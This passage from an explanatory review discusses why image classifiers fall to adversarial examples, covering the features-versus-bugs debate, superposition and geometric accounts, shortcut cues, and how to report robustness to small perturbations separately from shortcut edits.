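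Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to features, and that fixing every bug would still leave predictive features for an attacker to use. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since perturbations from which a new classifier learned nothing also failed to fool other networks. Nakkiran agrees that some adversarial examples come from features and others from bugs, so the disagreement is mostly about how common and how important each kind is.

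### Later evidence

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both relabelling experiments with similar results, then estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each successful attack, they measured how far it moved the average output of four similarly trained networks, and divided this by the usual distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near 0 suggests a bug in one network, and a value near 1 suggests a feature that the networks share.

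For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by at most 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. This suggests that very small attacks often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly exploit shared features. The measure counts whatever transfers between networks as a feature of the data, though similar networks might also share a flaw.

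*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether these features are "real" aspects of the world. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues made a set of small photographs in which only such features matched the labels. A classifier trained with labels (supervised learning) reached 64.5% of its usual accuracy on this set. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, reached only 7.4%. They conclude that the features are shortcuts for one way of training. But supervised learning had an advantage because the features came from a supervised network.

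In medical images, nonrobust features also stop working when conditions change. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling test on five datasets and scored above chance on all of them. On one set of tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. After blur, noise and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%.

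Other explanations concern the network more than the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. If an attacker activates feature i by a small amount δᵢ, and it overlaps with a target feature by εᵢ, the target's activation changes by

Σ δᵢ εᵢ.

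Many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. Among toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, those whose features overlapped more were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence from a ResNet18 is indirect because nobody can yet measure or control its overlap directly.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why small changes can fool a network. The pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10. Such a large region lies close to almost any picture, so a small change is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions tended to be more accurate under attack, but this correlation doesn't establish that having fewer dimensions caused the improvement.

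### Where visible shortcuts fit

The classifier's reliance on the source tag in horse pictures supports the premise of Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers use any signal that predicts the label. It doesn't show that the faint patterns in gradient attacks predict the label. The tag is visible and survives small changes to its pixels, so it counts as robust if the set of allowed changes, Δ, contains only small ones, but as non-robust if Δ also includes pasting and removing tags.

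The camera traces in the shampoo bottle photographs are closer to what Ilyas and colleagues describe, because people would hardly notice them and a gradient attack seemed to exploit them. But the researchers had created that shortcut themselves.

The baseball that makes a network classify a whale as a shark doesn't fit either account neatly. Baseballs don't predict sharks, so the baseball isn't a useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. The shared detector behind the error looks more like the overlap that Gorton and Lewis describe, though it could also be a bug in the one network that Carter and colleagues tested.

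A shortcut is useful to an attacker only if it keeps working in other pictures, and some misleading cues rarely do. Zhang and colleagues took the fine detail from photographs that a standard network had misclassified and combined it with the coarser content of correctly classified photographs. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of pairs. When they recombined the two parts of the same misclassified photograph, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time.

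### Separate scores for small changes and shortcut edits

Robustness to small changes and robustness to shortcut edits should have separate scores, because one can improve while the other worsens, and an average could hide this trade-off. Moayeri and colleagues found such a trade-off in networks trained against L2-limited attacks.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a model that resists small changes may still fail against more realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. That is reasonable if the attacker can also make small changes, but it may not hold if the attacker can only crop a photograph or stick a note on an apple, since a model could be sensitive to faint patterns and still ignore the note.

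A robustness score for small changes should be reported with the size limit and the attacks used. A score for a shortcut edit should be reported with the control result, the share of errors that went to the target class, the number of pictures and edits tried, and the question put to the human judges. Researchers who want one worst-case figure can add the share of pictures that the model still classified correctly under every change of both kinds. That figure is comparable only between models tested on the same list of changes, because a longer list can only lower it.
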